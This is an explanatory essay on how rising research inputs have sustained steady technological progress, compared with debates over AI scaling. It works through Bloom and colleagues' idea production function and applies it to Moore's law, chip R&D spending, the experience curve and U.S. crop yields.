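# Rising research inputs behind steady technological progress, compared with AI scaling

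## The dispute and the arithmetic of research productivity

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially the large language models that write text and computer code, have improved year after year. Meanwhile, the companies that build them have multiplied the computing power, money and researchers they use. Critics consider this method wasteful and think it will falter once these inputs can no longer multiply. Others reply that successful technologies have needed multiplying inputs too, and their first example is computer chips.

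The philosopher Toby Ord made the critics' case in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He argued that steady gains in accuracy take exponentially more computing power, which computer scientists usually see as a sign of an impractical approach. He added in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that inputs cannot grow exponentially for ever, so the gains from them are time-limited. A reader in the thread raised OpenAI's counter-argument that the value of AI rises exponentially along with its costs.

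The comparison with older technologies comes from economics. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, explains it in *Draft for comment*, an essay on economic growth. He writes that ideas get harder to find, but growth has stayed exponential in cases such as chips because research inputs also grew exponentially. His explanation leaves open how fast inputs have to grow and how much progress they produce.

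### Growth as a product of two numbers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, offer a way to put numbers on both questions. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb start from an accounting identity:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × research effort

Research effort is the number of researchers, and research productivity is the growth rate divided by that number, so growth equals effort times productivity by definition. Suppose 1,000 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2% a year, and forty years later the same 2% takes 4,000 researchers. The yield has grown steadily throughout, while research productivity has fallen by three quarters.

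Firms report research budgets more often than head counts, so Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average income of a skilled worker, based on American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is a number of "effective researchers". A budget of $1 million buys 100 of them when a skilled worker earns $10,000, and a budget of $10 million still buys 100 when the worker earns $100,000. This number is not a head count, because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials, according to an OECD review of the evidence.

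Dividing research spending by wages measures research input better than correcting it for inflation, because wages rise faster than prices in a growing economy. If the same hundred people could keep a technology growing at the same rate indefinitely, their inflation-adjusted cost would still rise every year, and an analyst who divided growth by that cost would wrongly conclude that research was becoming less productive. Dividing by wages avoids this error by measuring the input in units of people. It also partly addresses the worry that an expanding field hires weaker researchers, since they earn less and so add less to the total.

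The wage series may overstate growth in the number of effective researchers. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, and graduate pay would then rise more slowly than pay for a given level of ability. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with GDP per person in place of graduate pay and got similar results.

Bloom and colleagues test the hypothesis that research productivity stays constant. If it did, a fixed number of researchers would produce the same percentage growth every year, and doubling their number would double the growth rate. Many models of economic growth assume this, but chips show that it can be far from the facts. With constant research productivity, the eighteenfold rise in chip research between 1971 and 2014 would have cut the doubling time of chip density from two years to about forty days. Bloom and colleagues treat the doubling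 time as having stayed at about two years.

### Why steady growth needs rising effort

To describe falling research productivity, Bloom and colleagues use an equation that economists call an idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Here A is the level of the technology, S is research effort and α is a constant that sets the scale. Research productivity is the term α × A^(−β), which stays constant if β is zero and falls as the technology improves if β is above zero. Each doubling of A cuts research productivity by about 13% if β is 0.2, by half if β is 1, and by about 91% if β is 3.4.

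The condition for steady growth follows in two steps. The factor A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. If growth is to stay constant, S has to rise fast enough to cancel that shrinkage exactly, so the growth rate of research effort, g_S, must equal β times the growth rate of the technology, g_A. Turned round:

g_A = g_S / β

Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 0.2 for chips. Research effort growing at 7% a year then supports growth of 7 / 0.2 = 35% a year in chip density, which doubles it every two years (these rates compound continuously). For the American economy as a whole, they estimate a β of 3.4, measuring technology by total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Research effort growing at about 5% a year then supports productivity growth of only 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5% a year. According to *From Balanced Growth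 to Innovation Cycles* (2026), a later paper on growth theory, the journal version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), puts the economy's β at 3.1. At that value, 1.5% growth would need research effort to rise by a little under 5% a year, so the difference hardly matters here.

Research productivity has fallen faster in chips, by 6.8% a year, than in the whole economy, where it has fallen by about 5%. Yet chips have the mildest diminishing returns of any case for which Bloom and colleagues report a clear decline. Each doubling of chip density reduced research productivity only a little, but chip makers expanded research so quickly, and chips improved so much as a result, that the total decline was large.

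Under the equation, progress continues if research inputs stop growing, but its percentage rate declines each year. If research effort froze, a technology with the β of chips and growth of 35% a year would slow to about 21% after ten years and about 15% after twenty. An economy with a β of 3.4 and growth of 1.5% would slow to about 1.0% and then 0.7%. On this arithmetic, critics are right that steady growth depends on rising inputs. The arithmetic does not support the stronger idea that progress halts when inputs level off, although a physical limit, which the equation leaves out, could still halt it.

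Some readers object to the word "harder". Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the 2017 paper, questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Crawford illustrates the objection with a company whose five salespeople each sell $1 million a year. The next year it has ten, each still sells $1 million, and total sales have doubled. If the company doubles every year, its growth rate stays the same while its sales force doubles, so "productivity", measured as growth rate per salesperson, halves, a result any sales manager would find absurd. Bloom and colleagues accept much of this, and say "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

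How much the objection matters in a given case depends on β. When β is exactly 1, as with the sales team, each person's absolute contribution stays the same while the percentage contribution falls. When β is below 1, as with chips, the absolute contribution rises. A researcher today adds far more transistors to a chip than a researcher did in 1971, but a far smaller percentage, so "ideas are getting harder to find" is true of chips only for percentage gains. When β is above 1, both contributions fall. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) puts β at about 3 for the whole economy, which means that even improvements of a fixed absolute size are getting harder to achieve.

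### Where the equation came from

The equation arose as a repair to an earlier one. In 1990 Paul Romer published the model of growth that later won him a Nobel prize, and in it he made the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of people doing research, which amounts to setting β at zero. He chose that form partly for convenience and wrote that whether research opportunities were petering out was an empirical question. In 1995 Jones pointed out that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had grown about fivefold between 1950 and 1987, with no comparable rise in economic growth. He added a parameter that lets past discoveries make new ones harder, or easier, to find. (His φ is the same thing as 1 − β.)

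Two other economists reached similar conclusions with different models. In 1997, Samuel Kortum treated research as a random search in which a new technique is worth patenting only if it beats the best existing one. The better the existing technique, the longer it takes to find its successor, so the number of researchers has to rise exponentially to keep the flow of patented inventions constant. In 1998, Paul Segerstrom modeled technology as a ladder on which each rung raises quality by the same percentage but is harder to reach than the last.

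Economists call this family of models semi-endogenous growth theory. Growth is endogenous because research inside the model produces it, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers can grow, and ultimately on population growth, which the model takes as given. With β above zero, a permanent research subsidy speeds growth up for a time and leaves technology at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached. If β were zero, the subsidy would raise the growth rate permanently.

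### Duplicated work and the returns to research

A second parameter allows for the chance that researchers get in one another's way. Two laboratories may make the same discovery in the same month. Economists write S^λ in place of S:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S^λ

Doubling research effort at a given moment doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 68% if λ is 0.75. Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 in their main results. They argue that dividing by wages already accounts for weaker recruits, that duplication probably matters less when research grows gradually than when it jumps, and that economists disagree on the right value. When they use 0.75 instead, research productivity still falls, but more slowly, by 5.1% a year for chips and 4.1% for the economy.

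With λ in the equation, the steady-growth condition becomes g_A = (λ / β) × g_S. The ratio λ / β is called the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If λ is 1, r is 5 for chips, so one doubling of research goes with five doublings of density, a 32-fold gain. For the economy, where β is 3.4, r is about 0.3, so one doubling of research raises productivity by about 23%.

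Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* that r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the research behind it, once both grow exponentially. This makes r easy to estimate roughly. It also makes λ less of a problem than it looks, because a lower λ proportionally lowers the estimate of β from the same data, so r is unchanged. Data from steady growth can therefore be used to estimate r, but are little help in estimating λ or β separately. The value of λ matters most when research surges suddenly, because crowding then has its full effect.

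The larger uncertainty is over what to count as research. In computer chess, an example from Erdil and colleagues, one could count the people who work on the leading chess programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group starts from a very low base and can grow much faster than the broad one. Since r has the growth rate of research in its denominator, the narrow count then gives a lower r for the same progress. Erdil and colleagues also note that better software may come partly from the computing power that programmers use for experiments, which a count of programmers leaves out.

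### What to measure as progress

The equations above apply to a quantity that can grow by a constant percentage for a long time, as chip density has. Arguments about AI often mix this kind of quantity with two others that behave differently.

Life expectancy grows linearly. In the United States it has risen by about 1.8 years per decade on average. That gain is 2.6% of a life expectancy of 70 and 2.3% of a life expectancy of 80, so the percentage growth rate falls even when the gain in years stays the same. Bloom and colleagues therefore measure medical progress in years of life saved. They report no β for medicine because its value would depend on the choice of unit.

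Test scores are different again, because they cannot pass 100%. A system that starts at 20% and gains ten points a year reaches 100% in year eight, and its score then stops rising even if its abilities keep improving. Point gains can mislead even before that, since going from 90% to 99% adds only nine points but cuts mistakes to a tenth.

An invented example shows how much the apparent trend depends on the choice of measure and axis. Suppose a system's developers use ten times as much computing power each year, and its test score rises by ten points each time. The last column converts the score into an index that doubles with every ten points.

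| Year | Computing power | Test score | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 30% | 2 |
| 2 | 100 | 40% | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 50% | 8 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 60% | 16 |

The score is a straight line when plotted against the year. Plotted against computing power on a plain axis, it rises steeply and then flattens, with the first thirty points in the first tenth of the axis and the last ten spread over the rest. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal multiples, so 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are evenly spaced and the score is a straight line again. The chart that OpenAI released with its o1 model in 2024, which Forethought reproduces, plots accuracy on a hard school mathematics exam against computing power on a logarithmic axis. The index curves upward on a plain vertical axis and is straight on a logarithmic one.

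All of these charts accurately show the same five rows, so a critic can point to the flattening curve and a company to the straight line.

The index is also arbitrary. Its r, measured against computing power, is about 0.3. If the index rose tenfold with every ten points, r would be 1, and the same record would show no diminishing returns of this kind. Erdil and colleagues recommend choosing whichever version of a measure should grow exponentially when its inputs do, which rules out the raw score but does not settle how steep the index should be. A measure with a meaning outside the test is safer. For the chess program Stockfish, they measure how much less computing power a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. Halving that requirement is the same saving in any year, however the points on a rating scale are spaced.

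## Computer chips and Moore's law

A computer chip is a piece of silicon with many transistors, the tiny switches that do a computer's arithmetic. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, saw that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and forecast another decade of the same. In 1975 he lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years. The industry stayed close to that pace for about four decades, and people began to call the forecast Moore's law.

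No principle of physics requires the doubling. Bloom and colleagues note that chip makers often treated it as a target for their research programs. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) describes Moore's law as a coordination device for an industry whose technology made repeated doublings plausible for a long time.

The doublings came mainly from shrinking transistors. Each new generation of manufacturing made the smallest features on a chip about 30% smaller in each direction, so a transistor took up about half its old area (0.7 × 0.7) and twice as many fitted on the same silicon. If a square centimetre of silicon still costs the same to process, the cost of a transistor also halves. A new generation every two years would then cut that cost by 29% a year, and one every three years by 21%. This is consistent with the historical record. Kenneth Flamm's *Measuring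 Moore's Law* (2018) reports that the cost of making a transistor fell by 20 to 30% a year on average.

### How Bloom and colleagues counted chip research

To estimate research effort in chips, Bloom and colleagues started with the research budgets of 30 chip makers around the world and 11 companies that make equipment for chip factories. They included firms that later faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, because leaving them out would understate early spending and exaggerate its growth. Intel, the best-known chip maker of later decades, accounted for only 0.4% of estimated chip research in 1971.

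Many of these companies also make other products, so Bloom and colleagues use patents to estimate how much of the companies' research went into chips. Their narrow count multiplies every firm's research budget by the share of its U.S. patents that fall in the semiconductor class. Intel's share dropped from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010, so this method leaves out most of Intel's later spending. Their broad count includes the whole budget of a specialist such as Intel and applies patent shares only to conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung. In some versions they also halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that make memory chips, because even these firms' semiconductor patents may cover more than Moore's law.

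The table gives their results for 1971 to 2014. The last column, calculated from their figures, divides the 21.5 doublings that a steady two-year pace produces in 43 years by the number of times research effort doubled.

| Which research counts | Rise in research effort | Yearly fall in research productivity | Doublings of transistor count per doubling of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.2 |
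| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| Narrow, conglomerates at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.2 |
| Broad, conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.5 |
| Intel and AMD | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.5 |

Bloom and colleagues assume that transistor counts grew by 35% a year throughout, so in every row of the table research productivity fell by the same factor as effort rose. If Moore's law slowed before 2014, productivity fell further than the table shows.

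The rows for Intel are a poor guide to how much harder it became to improve chips. Intel was three years old in 1971 and had a tiny research budget, and it grew into the largest spender in the industry. Dividing the whole industry's progress by Intel's research therefore mixes Intel's growth with the difficulty of the work. The range from 8-fold to 26-fold is the better measure of the uncertainty.

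An early draft of the study put the rise in chip research at more than 75-fold. The September 2017 working paper, the source of the table, reduced it to 18-fold, and the version that Bloom and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020 also gives "more than 18 times". The estimate can change several-fold depending on how researchers weight the budgets of firms that do many things. Under every weighting in the table, though, research effort rose at least eightfold while chips kept improving at the same percentage rate.

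Chip research may have acquired other aims, such as saving power, that a count of transistors misses. The economist Matt Clancy writes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that, for research to have stayed as productive as it was in the early 1970s, the share aimed at packing in transistors would have had to fall from 100% to about 5%. He doubts that it fell nearly that far, but a smaller shift is quite possible. If half of chip research in 2014 had other aims, the effort behind transistor counts rose ninefold, and each doubling of that effort accompanied almost seven doublings of the count. Correcting for the shift would make the diminishing returns in chips look even milder.

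### What eighteen times the research bought

Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore came with about five doublings of transistor count, which corresponds to the β of 0.2 in the previous section.

Their measure of progress is the number of transistors on a chip, and some of the growth in that number came from bigger chips. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres of silicon. One of its largest processors of 2014 had about 5.6 billion on some 660 square millimetres. The count rose about 2.4 million-fold between the two, close to the three million-fold rise of the steady trend. Transistors per square millimetre rose only about 44,000-fold, which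 is 15 doublings, or 25% a year.

Other evidence points to a similar pace for density in this strict sense. eeNews Europe's *How long has the semiconductor industry got?* describes progress as a series of pulses, in which density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly at all for at least three. A tenfold rise every nine years is about 26% a year. On Flamm's figures, transistor cost halved between 14 and 22 times if it kept falling for the whole 43 years.

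These measures give fairly similar results. Each doubling of research came with about 3.7 doublings of transistors per square millimetre and roughly three to five halvings of cost. This puts β between 0.2 and 0.3, far below the 3.4 for the whole American economy. Progress was uneven from year to year, which the smooth line of Moore's law does not show, but the returns to research were high by all of these measures.

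### Why chip makers kept spending

Research productivity in chips halved about every ten years, so chip makers had to double their research about every ten years to keep chips improving at the same pace. Bloom and colleagues argue that companies kept investing heavily despite this fall because almost every industry uses computing, so demand for better chips grew quickly enough to make the extra research worthwhile. On this reading, the spending largely caused the steep fall in productivity.

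The industry's size supports the demand account. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) reports that chip making rose from 0.04% of American GDP in 1958 to 0.77% in 1997, while GDP itself grew. Whether demand or research came first is harder to show. Cheaper transistors opened new markets, such as personal computers and mobile phones, and the revenue from those markets paid for the next generation of research. The idea production function takes research effort as given, so it cannot separate demand that drew in research from demand that research created.

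### The bill since 2014

Industry surveys give rough figures for years after the study's last. Chip companies worldwide spent $56.0 billion on research in 2014, according to Design & Reuse's *Top Semiconductor R&D Leaders Ranked for 2014* (2015). Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record* (2021) gives $68.4 billion for 2020. For 2023, TechInsights' *America's Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* (2024) puts Intel's $16.0 billion at 16% of the world total, implying a total of about $100 billion.

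Research spending thus grew by 3.3% a year from 2014 to 2020. If graduate pay rose by 3 to 4% a year, as seems likely, the effective number of researchers hardly grew. Spending then rose by about 13% a year until 2023. Over the whole nine years, the effective number of researchers grew by roughly 3% a year, less than half the rate from 1971 to 2014. With a β of 0.2, research effort growing at 3% a year can sustain growth of about 15% a year in transistor counts, which means a doubling about every four and a half years. The comparison is loose, because the surveys may not cover the equipment makers that Bloom and colleagues include, and because research takes years to reach products. Still, it suggests that slower growth in research was one reason Moore's law slowed.

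Chip companies' research spending has grown faster than analysts expected. An early 2021 forecast reported by Evertiq had it reaching $89.3 billion in 2025, but it passed that mark by 2023. According to TechSpot, the twenty largest chip companies alone spent nearly $99 billion in 2024, 17% more than the year before. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that companies use for AI, raised its research budget by 47% to $12.5 billion. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, raised its research budget by 8.8% to $6.36 billion.

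Chip firms fund their research from sales, and AI now supplies a large part of those sales. Evertiq (2026) puts the 2025 chip market at a record $831 billion, with nearly 68% going to the ten largest suppliers. According to Gartner (2026), AI chips and the memory and networking parts used with them brought in nearly a third of the industry's sales that year. The market grew by 21%, and Nvidia alone produced more than 35% of the growth (Gartner, 2026). That growth rate and the $831 billion total imply sales of about $690 billion in 2024, so the twenty largest firms spent roughly a seventh of the industry's revenue on research.

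The 18-fold figure leaves out the cost of factories for a new generation of chips, because companies record factories as capital spending rather than research. In 2025 Samsung Electronics spent 52.2 trillion won on capital equipment and 37.7 trillion won on research, a total of about $59 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung tops global chipmakers with nearly $59.2 bil. in investment* (2026). TSMC spent 69.4 trillion won on both combined. Samsung also makes phones and televisions, so its total covers more than chips.

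A leading-edge chip factory cost around $1 billion in the mid-1990s and around $20 billion by the early 2020s. Its most expensive tools are lithography machines, which use light to print the circuit pattern onto the silicon. Printing the smallest features takes extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use it. A standard one costs well over $150 million, and the newest model more than $350 million. By industry estimates, designing an advanced chip cost about $50 million for the 2011 generation and about $500 million for the 2020 generation, although a firm that reuses earlier designs pays much less.

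Few companies can still afford to manufacture chips at the leading edge. In the early 2000s around two dozen firms did. GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer, dropped out in 2018, which left TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Progress continued over this period, but rising costs concentrated it in fewer firms, and each remaining firm needed a much larger market to recover its spending.

### What slowed and what kept going

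People often use "Moore's law" for several trends that moved together until about 2005 and then diverged. For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion, it switches faster, yet each square millimetre of chip uses the same power as before. By about 2005, engineers could lower the voltage little further because current had begun to leak through transistors that were switched off, so faster chips would have overheated.

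Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stalled as a result. It rose from under one million in 1971 to nearly four billion in 2004 and has less than doubled since. Designers responded by putting several processors on each chip, which helps only when software can divide its work into pieces that run at the same time.

The decline in transistor cost slowed later. Flamm's 2018 paper says the 20 to 30% annual decline held "as long as it continued". In the generations since the early 2010s, the price of processing a given area of silicon has risen almost as fast as transistors have shrunk, so the cost of each transistor has fallen much more slowly, or by some estimates not at all. The blog post *Eroom's law strikes again* ("Eroom" is "Moore" backwards) attributes much of the slowdown in computing power to the growing research effort that each step requires.

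Transistor counts have continued to rise, though more slowly than before. Lu argues that shrinking transistors is no longer enough, and that more of the improvement in computing now has to come from lower-precision arithmetic, better memory systems, and software and hardware designed to fit each other.

AI chips have gained most from these changes. Training a language model consists largely of multiplications that a chip can do in parallel, so extra transistors are useful even when none of them runs faster. Using sales and prices for 24 AI chips, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance buyers got per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36 to 66%). At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave the same rate in November 2026.

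Growth of 49% a year is slightly faster than Moore's doubling every two years, which is 41% a year. The gains came in bursts, as the earlier gains in density did. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300, which buyers first received in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 of 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, so it also grew by about 49% a year over those nine years.

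Several features of the measure affect how well it compares with Moore's law. Epoch AI uses the peak speed on each chip's specification sheet, but real programs run slower. It adjusts for the precision of the arithmetic, so doing more calculations by using shorter numbers doesn't raise a chip's measured performance, although it saves AI developers a good deal of money. The prices also include the sellers' profit. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what the companies pay to have them made, and at that price one Google chip offers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average purchase at the end of 2025. Nvidia's profit margin accounts for part of that gap. If competition cut the margin, performance per dollar would make a one-time jump without any technical progress.

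### The experience curve

Bloom and colleagues relate progress in chips to research effort, while an older tradition relates technological progress to production. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes, proposed that unit cost falls by a fixed share each time the total number built doubles. Economists and engineers call this pattern Wright's law or the experience curve. A common explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing, so the number of units made is a proxy for the effort put into improving them.

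Moore's law relates cost to the calendar and Wright's law relates it to cumulative production, so the two appear to be rivals. Devendra Sahal pointed out that they become the same law when production grows exponentially. The argument takes three lines:

cost = c₀ × e^(−m × t)

cumulative production = x₀ × e^(g × t)

cost = c₀ × (cumulative production / x₀)^(−m/g)

The first line is the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls at a constant rate m over time t. In the second line, cumulative production grows at a constant rate g. Solving the second line for t and substituting the result into the first gives the third line, which is Wright's law with an exponent of m/g.

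Suppose the cost of a transistor halves every two years, while the total number ever made doubles every year. After two years the total has quadrupled and the cost has halved, so each doubling of production has cut cost by 29%. On a logarithmic scale, cost plotted against the year falls in a straight line. It also falls in a straight line when plotted against cumulative production, with both scales logarithmic. Neither chart can show whether time or production lowered the cost.

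*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well Wright's law and Moore's law forecast costs for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. The paper used hindcasting, which meant fitting each law to the data up to a past year, forecasting costs in later years, and comparing the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law a close second. A third hypothesis, that cost depends only on how much an industry makes in a given year, did worse over short periods but was not far off. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between the laws.

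The near tie had the cause Sahal had described. In almost every case cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, although the fit ranged from very good to rather poor. For each technology, Nagy and colleagues calculated the exponent m/g, which closely matched the exponent they got by fitting Wright's law directly. They also tried a model that included both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast badly, because the two variables had risen together and their separate contributions could not be determined.

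In their results, computer hardware improved faster than most technologies but followed a common pattern. The cost of beer, for example, also followed a version of Moore's law, though it fell much more slowly.

Moore's law therefore has a logarithmic input axis too. In the example, cost halves as production grows from 1 to 4 units, and halves again by 16. On a linear scale running to 256 units, cost drops steeply at first and then seems to flatten, just as AI test scores do when plotted against computing power on a linear scale. The steady line that made Moore's law famous depends on the industry continuing to multiply its output.

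The comparison is imperfect because under Wright's law each doubling of production cuts cost by a fixed percentage, while in the previous section's example each tenfold increase in computing power added a fixed number of points to the test score.

Diminishing returns also look more severe when the input is chip production than when it is research effort, even though the technical progress is the same. In the example, one doubling of production brings half a doubling in the number of transistors a dollar buys, while one doubling of research effort brought several doublings. Any comparison with AI has to use the same kind of input for both, since companies buy computing power in bulk but not researchers.

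Separating the explanations would require a period when production did not grow steadily over time. Nagy and colleagues had few such cases, because output in their data rarely fell by much. The AI boom may be one. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If cumulative production drove progress directly, performance per dollar should have begun to improve faster, but so far it has grown at 49% a year, the same as its average since 2016.

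This is weak evidence against the experience curve. A new chip takes years to develop, so the boom may not yet have affected the products on sale, and Nvidia may have kept some of the gains as profit instead of passing them on to buyers. AI chips also depend on manufacturing methods that the industry developed for phones and other products, whose output grew far more slowly. If chips improve faster over the next few years, that would support the view that production drives progress. If they improve at the same rate despite the extra production and research, that would count against both Wright's law and the equation of Bloom and colleagues, which also ties faster progress to a faster-growing input.

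## Crop yields

Crops have improved far more slowly than chips, with the average yield per acre of American farmland growing by about 1.5% a year. The record for crops is much longer, because the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has published corn yields since 1866, and it is long enough to test whether progress was exponential. Public spending on American farm research peaked in 2002 and then fell, so crops also offer some evidence about what happens when an input stops growing.

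### Four crops and the research behind them

Bloom and colleagues compared the yields of corn (maize), soybeans, cotton and wheat with research spending on each crop from 1969 to 2009. They measured yield as the harvest per acre planted, averaged over all American farms, so the figures reflect what farmers achieved rather than results on test plots. Because one bad season can hide years of progress, they smoothed each yield series and used the growth rate over the following five years as the output of research.

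"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" converts public and private spending on crop research in the United States into effective researchers, as it does for chips. It uses earlier studies to split the spending between crops. The narrow count covers only research on improving seeds through cross-breeding and genetic modification. The broad count adds research on protecting crops, such as new herbicides and pesticides. Both leave out research on machinery, farm management and the handling of crops after harvest.

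Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The table gives the changes from 1969 to 2009. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how fast yields were growing at the end of the period relative to the start.

| Crop | Rise in seed research | Fall in research productivity, seeds only | Rise in seed and protection research | Fall in research productivity, both | Yield growth rate, 2009 relative to 1969 |
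|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold | 52-fold | 5.3-fold | 12-fold | 0.4 times |
| Soybeans | 23-fold | 19-fold | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold | 1.3 times |
| Cotton | 11-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.7-fold | none (rose 1.3% a year) | 2.8 times |
| Wheat | 6-fold | 12-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold | 0.5 times |

Adding crop protection reduces the rise in corn research from 23-fold to 5.3-fold because seed research started from a small base. Seeds took at most 23% of the total in 1969 (5.3 divided by 23), since total research in 2009 was at least as large as seed research alone. Some later seed research also did a job that chemicals had done before, such as protecting plants from insects. The broad count is therefore fairer, because pest protection increases the harvest whether it comes from seeds or chemicals.

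On the broad count, cotton shows no decline in research productivity. Cotton yields were growing almost three times as fast in 2009 as in 1969, while research on the crop rose only 1.7-fold. That result depends heavily on the growth rates in two short periods, one at the start and one at the end. Corn's yield growth more than halved while research multiplied. The steady 1.5% is therefore an average over four crops that behaved quite differently.

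Corn yields grew 1.5% a year for 40 years, which is a little less than one doubling. Over those years, corn research doubled about two and a half times on the broad count and four and a half times on the narrow one. Each doubling of research thus came with between 0.2 and 0.4 of a doubling in yield, compared with about five doublings of transistor count for each doubling of chip research.

### A steady number of bushels

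*Historical Corn Grain Yields in the U.S.* (Nielsen, 2023) divides the long USDA series for corn, which does not look exponential, into three stretches. From 1866 to about 1936, yields stayed close to an average of 26 bushels an acre (a bushel of corn weighs about 25 kilograms). In the late 1930s farmers began to plant hybrid corn, which seed companies produce by crossing selected parent lines, and yields rose by about 0.8 bushels an acre each year. The annual gain more than doubled in the mid-1950s, to about 1.9 bushels an acre, as hybrids improved and farmers took up nitrogen fertiliser, pesticides and more machinery.

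Corn yields have risen at a roughly constant rate since 1956, and a straight line accounts for 93% of the variation in yields over that period. Genetically modified corn, which spread quickly from the mid-1990s, did not visibly change this trend, although some in the seed industry had forecast average yields near 300 bushels per acre by 2030.

A straight line and an exponential curve can both fit crop yield data fairly well, but their forecasts are easier to tell apart. *A Slowdown in U.S. Crop Yield Growth* (Boussios) gives corn yields of 38.2 bushels per acre in 1950 and 152.6 in 2010, an average gain of 1.9 bushels, or 2.3%, a year. Continued growth of 1.9 bushels a year would bring the yield to 183 bushels in 2026, while continued growth of 2.3% a year would bring it to 221. The USDA estimates the 2026 yield at 179.6 bushels, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Lowers Corn Yield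 to 179.6 BPA* (2026).

A baseline from two single years is crude, but weather is unlikely to explain a gap of 41 bushels. It would have had to push 2026 yields 19% below an exponential trend, nearly as far as the severe drought of 2012 pushed them below the linear trend. Decision Innovation Solutions' *A Historical Look Back and a Peek Into the Crystal Ball* puts the 2024 yield just above 179 bushels, also below the exponential forecast of 211.

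Soybeans and wheat follow the same pattern. farmdoc daily, a farm economics publication from the University of Illinois, finds that soybean yields have risen by an average of 0.42 bushels a year since 1950, and if anything a little faster recently. Wheat yields have risen by about 0.41 bushels a year, with similar trends over shorter periods.

Linear growth therefore describes the yields of these three crops better than constant percentage growth. A gain of 1.9 bushels per acre was 5% of the corn yield in 1950 and is about 1% now.

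Yields may have grown more slowly than the linear trend in recent years. Using data up to 2023, Boussios found that yields grew more slowly in the trends starting in 2013 for corn and soybeans and in 2015 for wheat than in the trends starting in 1988. For corn and wheat, the growth rate was less than half as high. The apparent slowdown in corn could be due to a run of poorer growing seasons (farmdoc daily, 2024). A decade of yields is too short to distinguish a lasting slowdown from bad weather, because weather causes most of the year-to-year change.

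The linear pattern in yields supports a fair criticism of Bloom and colleagues. The OECD review notes that American agricultural research as a whole stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by a steady number of bushels per acre each year. Percentage growth, and with it research productivity, fell by about a third, even though constant research effort kept producing the same yearly increase in yield.

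The objection depends on which research is counted. Total agricultural research includes work on many things besides corn. Research on corn itself rose about fivefold by the broad count, so the number of extra bushels per unit of research fell by around 80%. Measuring progress in bushels instead of percentages makes the decline smaller but does not remove it.

### What a yield figure leaves out

Average yields depend on more than research, which affects the results in the table. Weather is the most visible of the other influences, but it probably distorts the comparison least. Smoothing removes most of its swings, so it would matter only if growing conditions had steadily worsened or improved. They may have worsened somewhat. Ortiz-Bobea, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Large increases in public R&D investment are needed to avoid declines*, estimate that climate change will have lowered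 American farm productivity by about 5.6% by 2025 in a middle scenario, with a 95% interval from an 11.2% loss to a 0.2% gain. Spread over half a century, that is about 0.1 percentage points a year. Correcting for it would make the fall in research productivity only slightly smaller.

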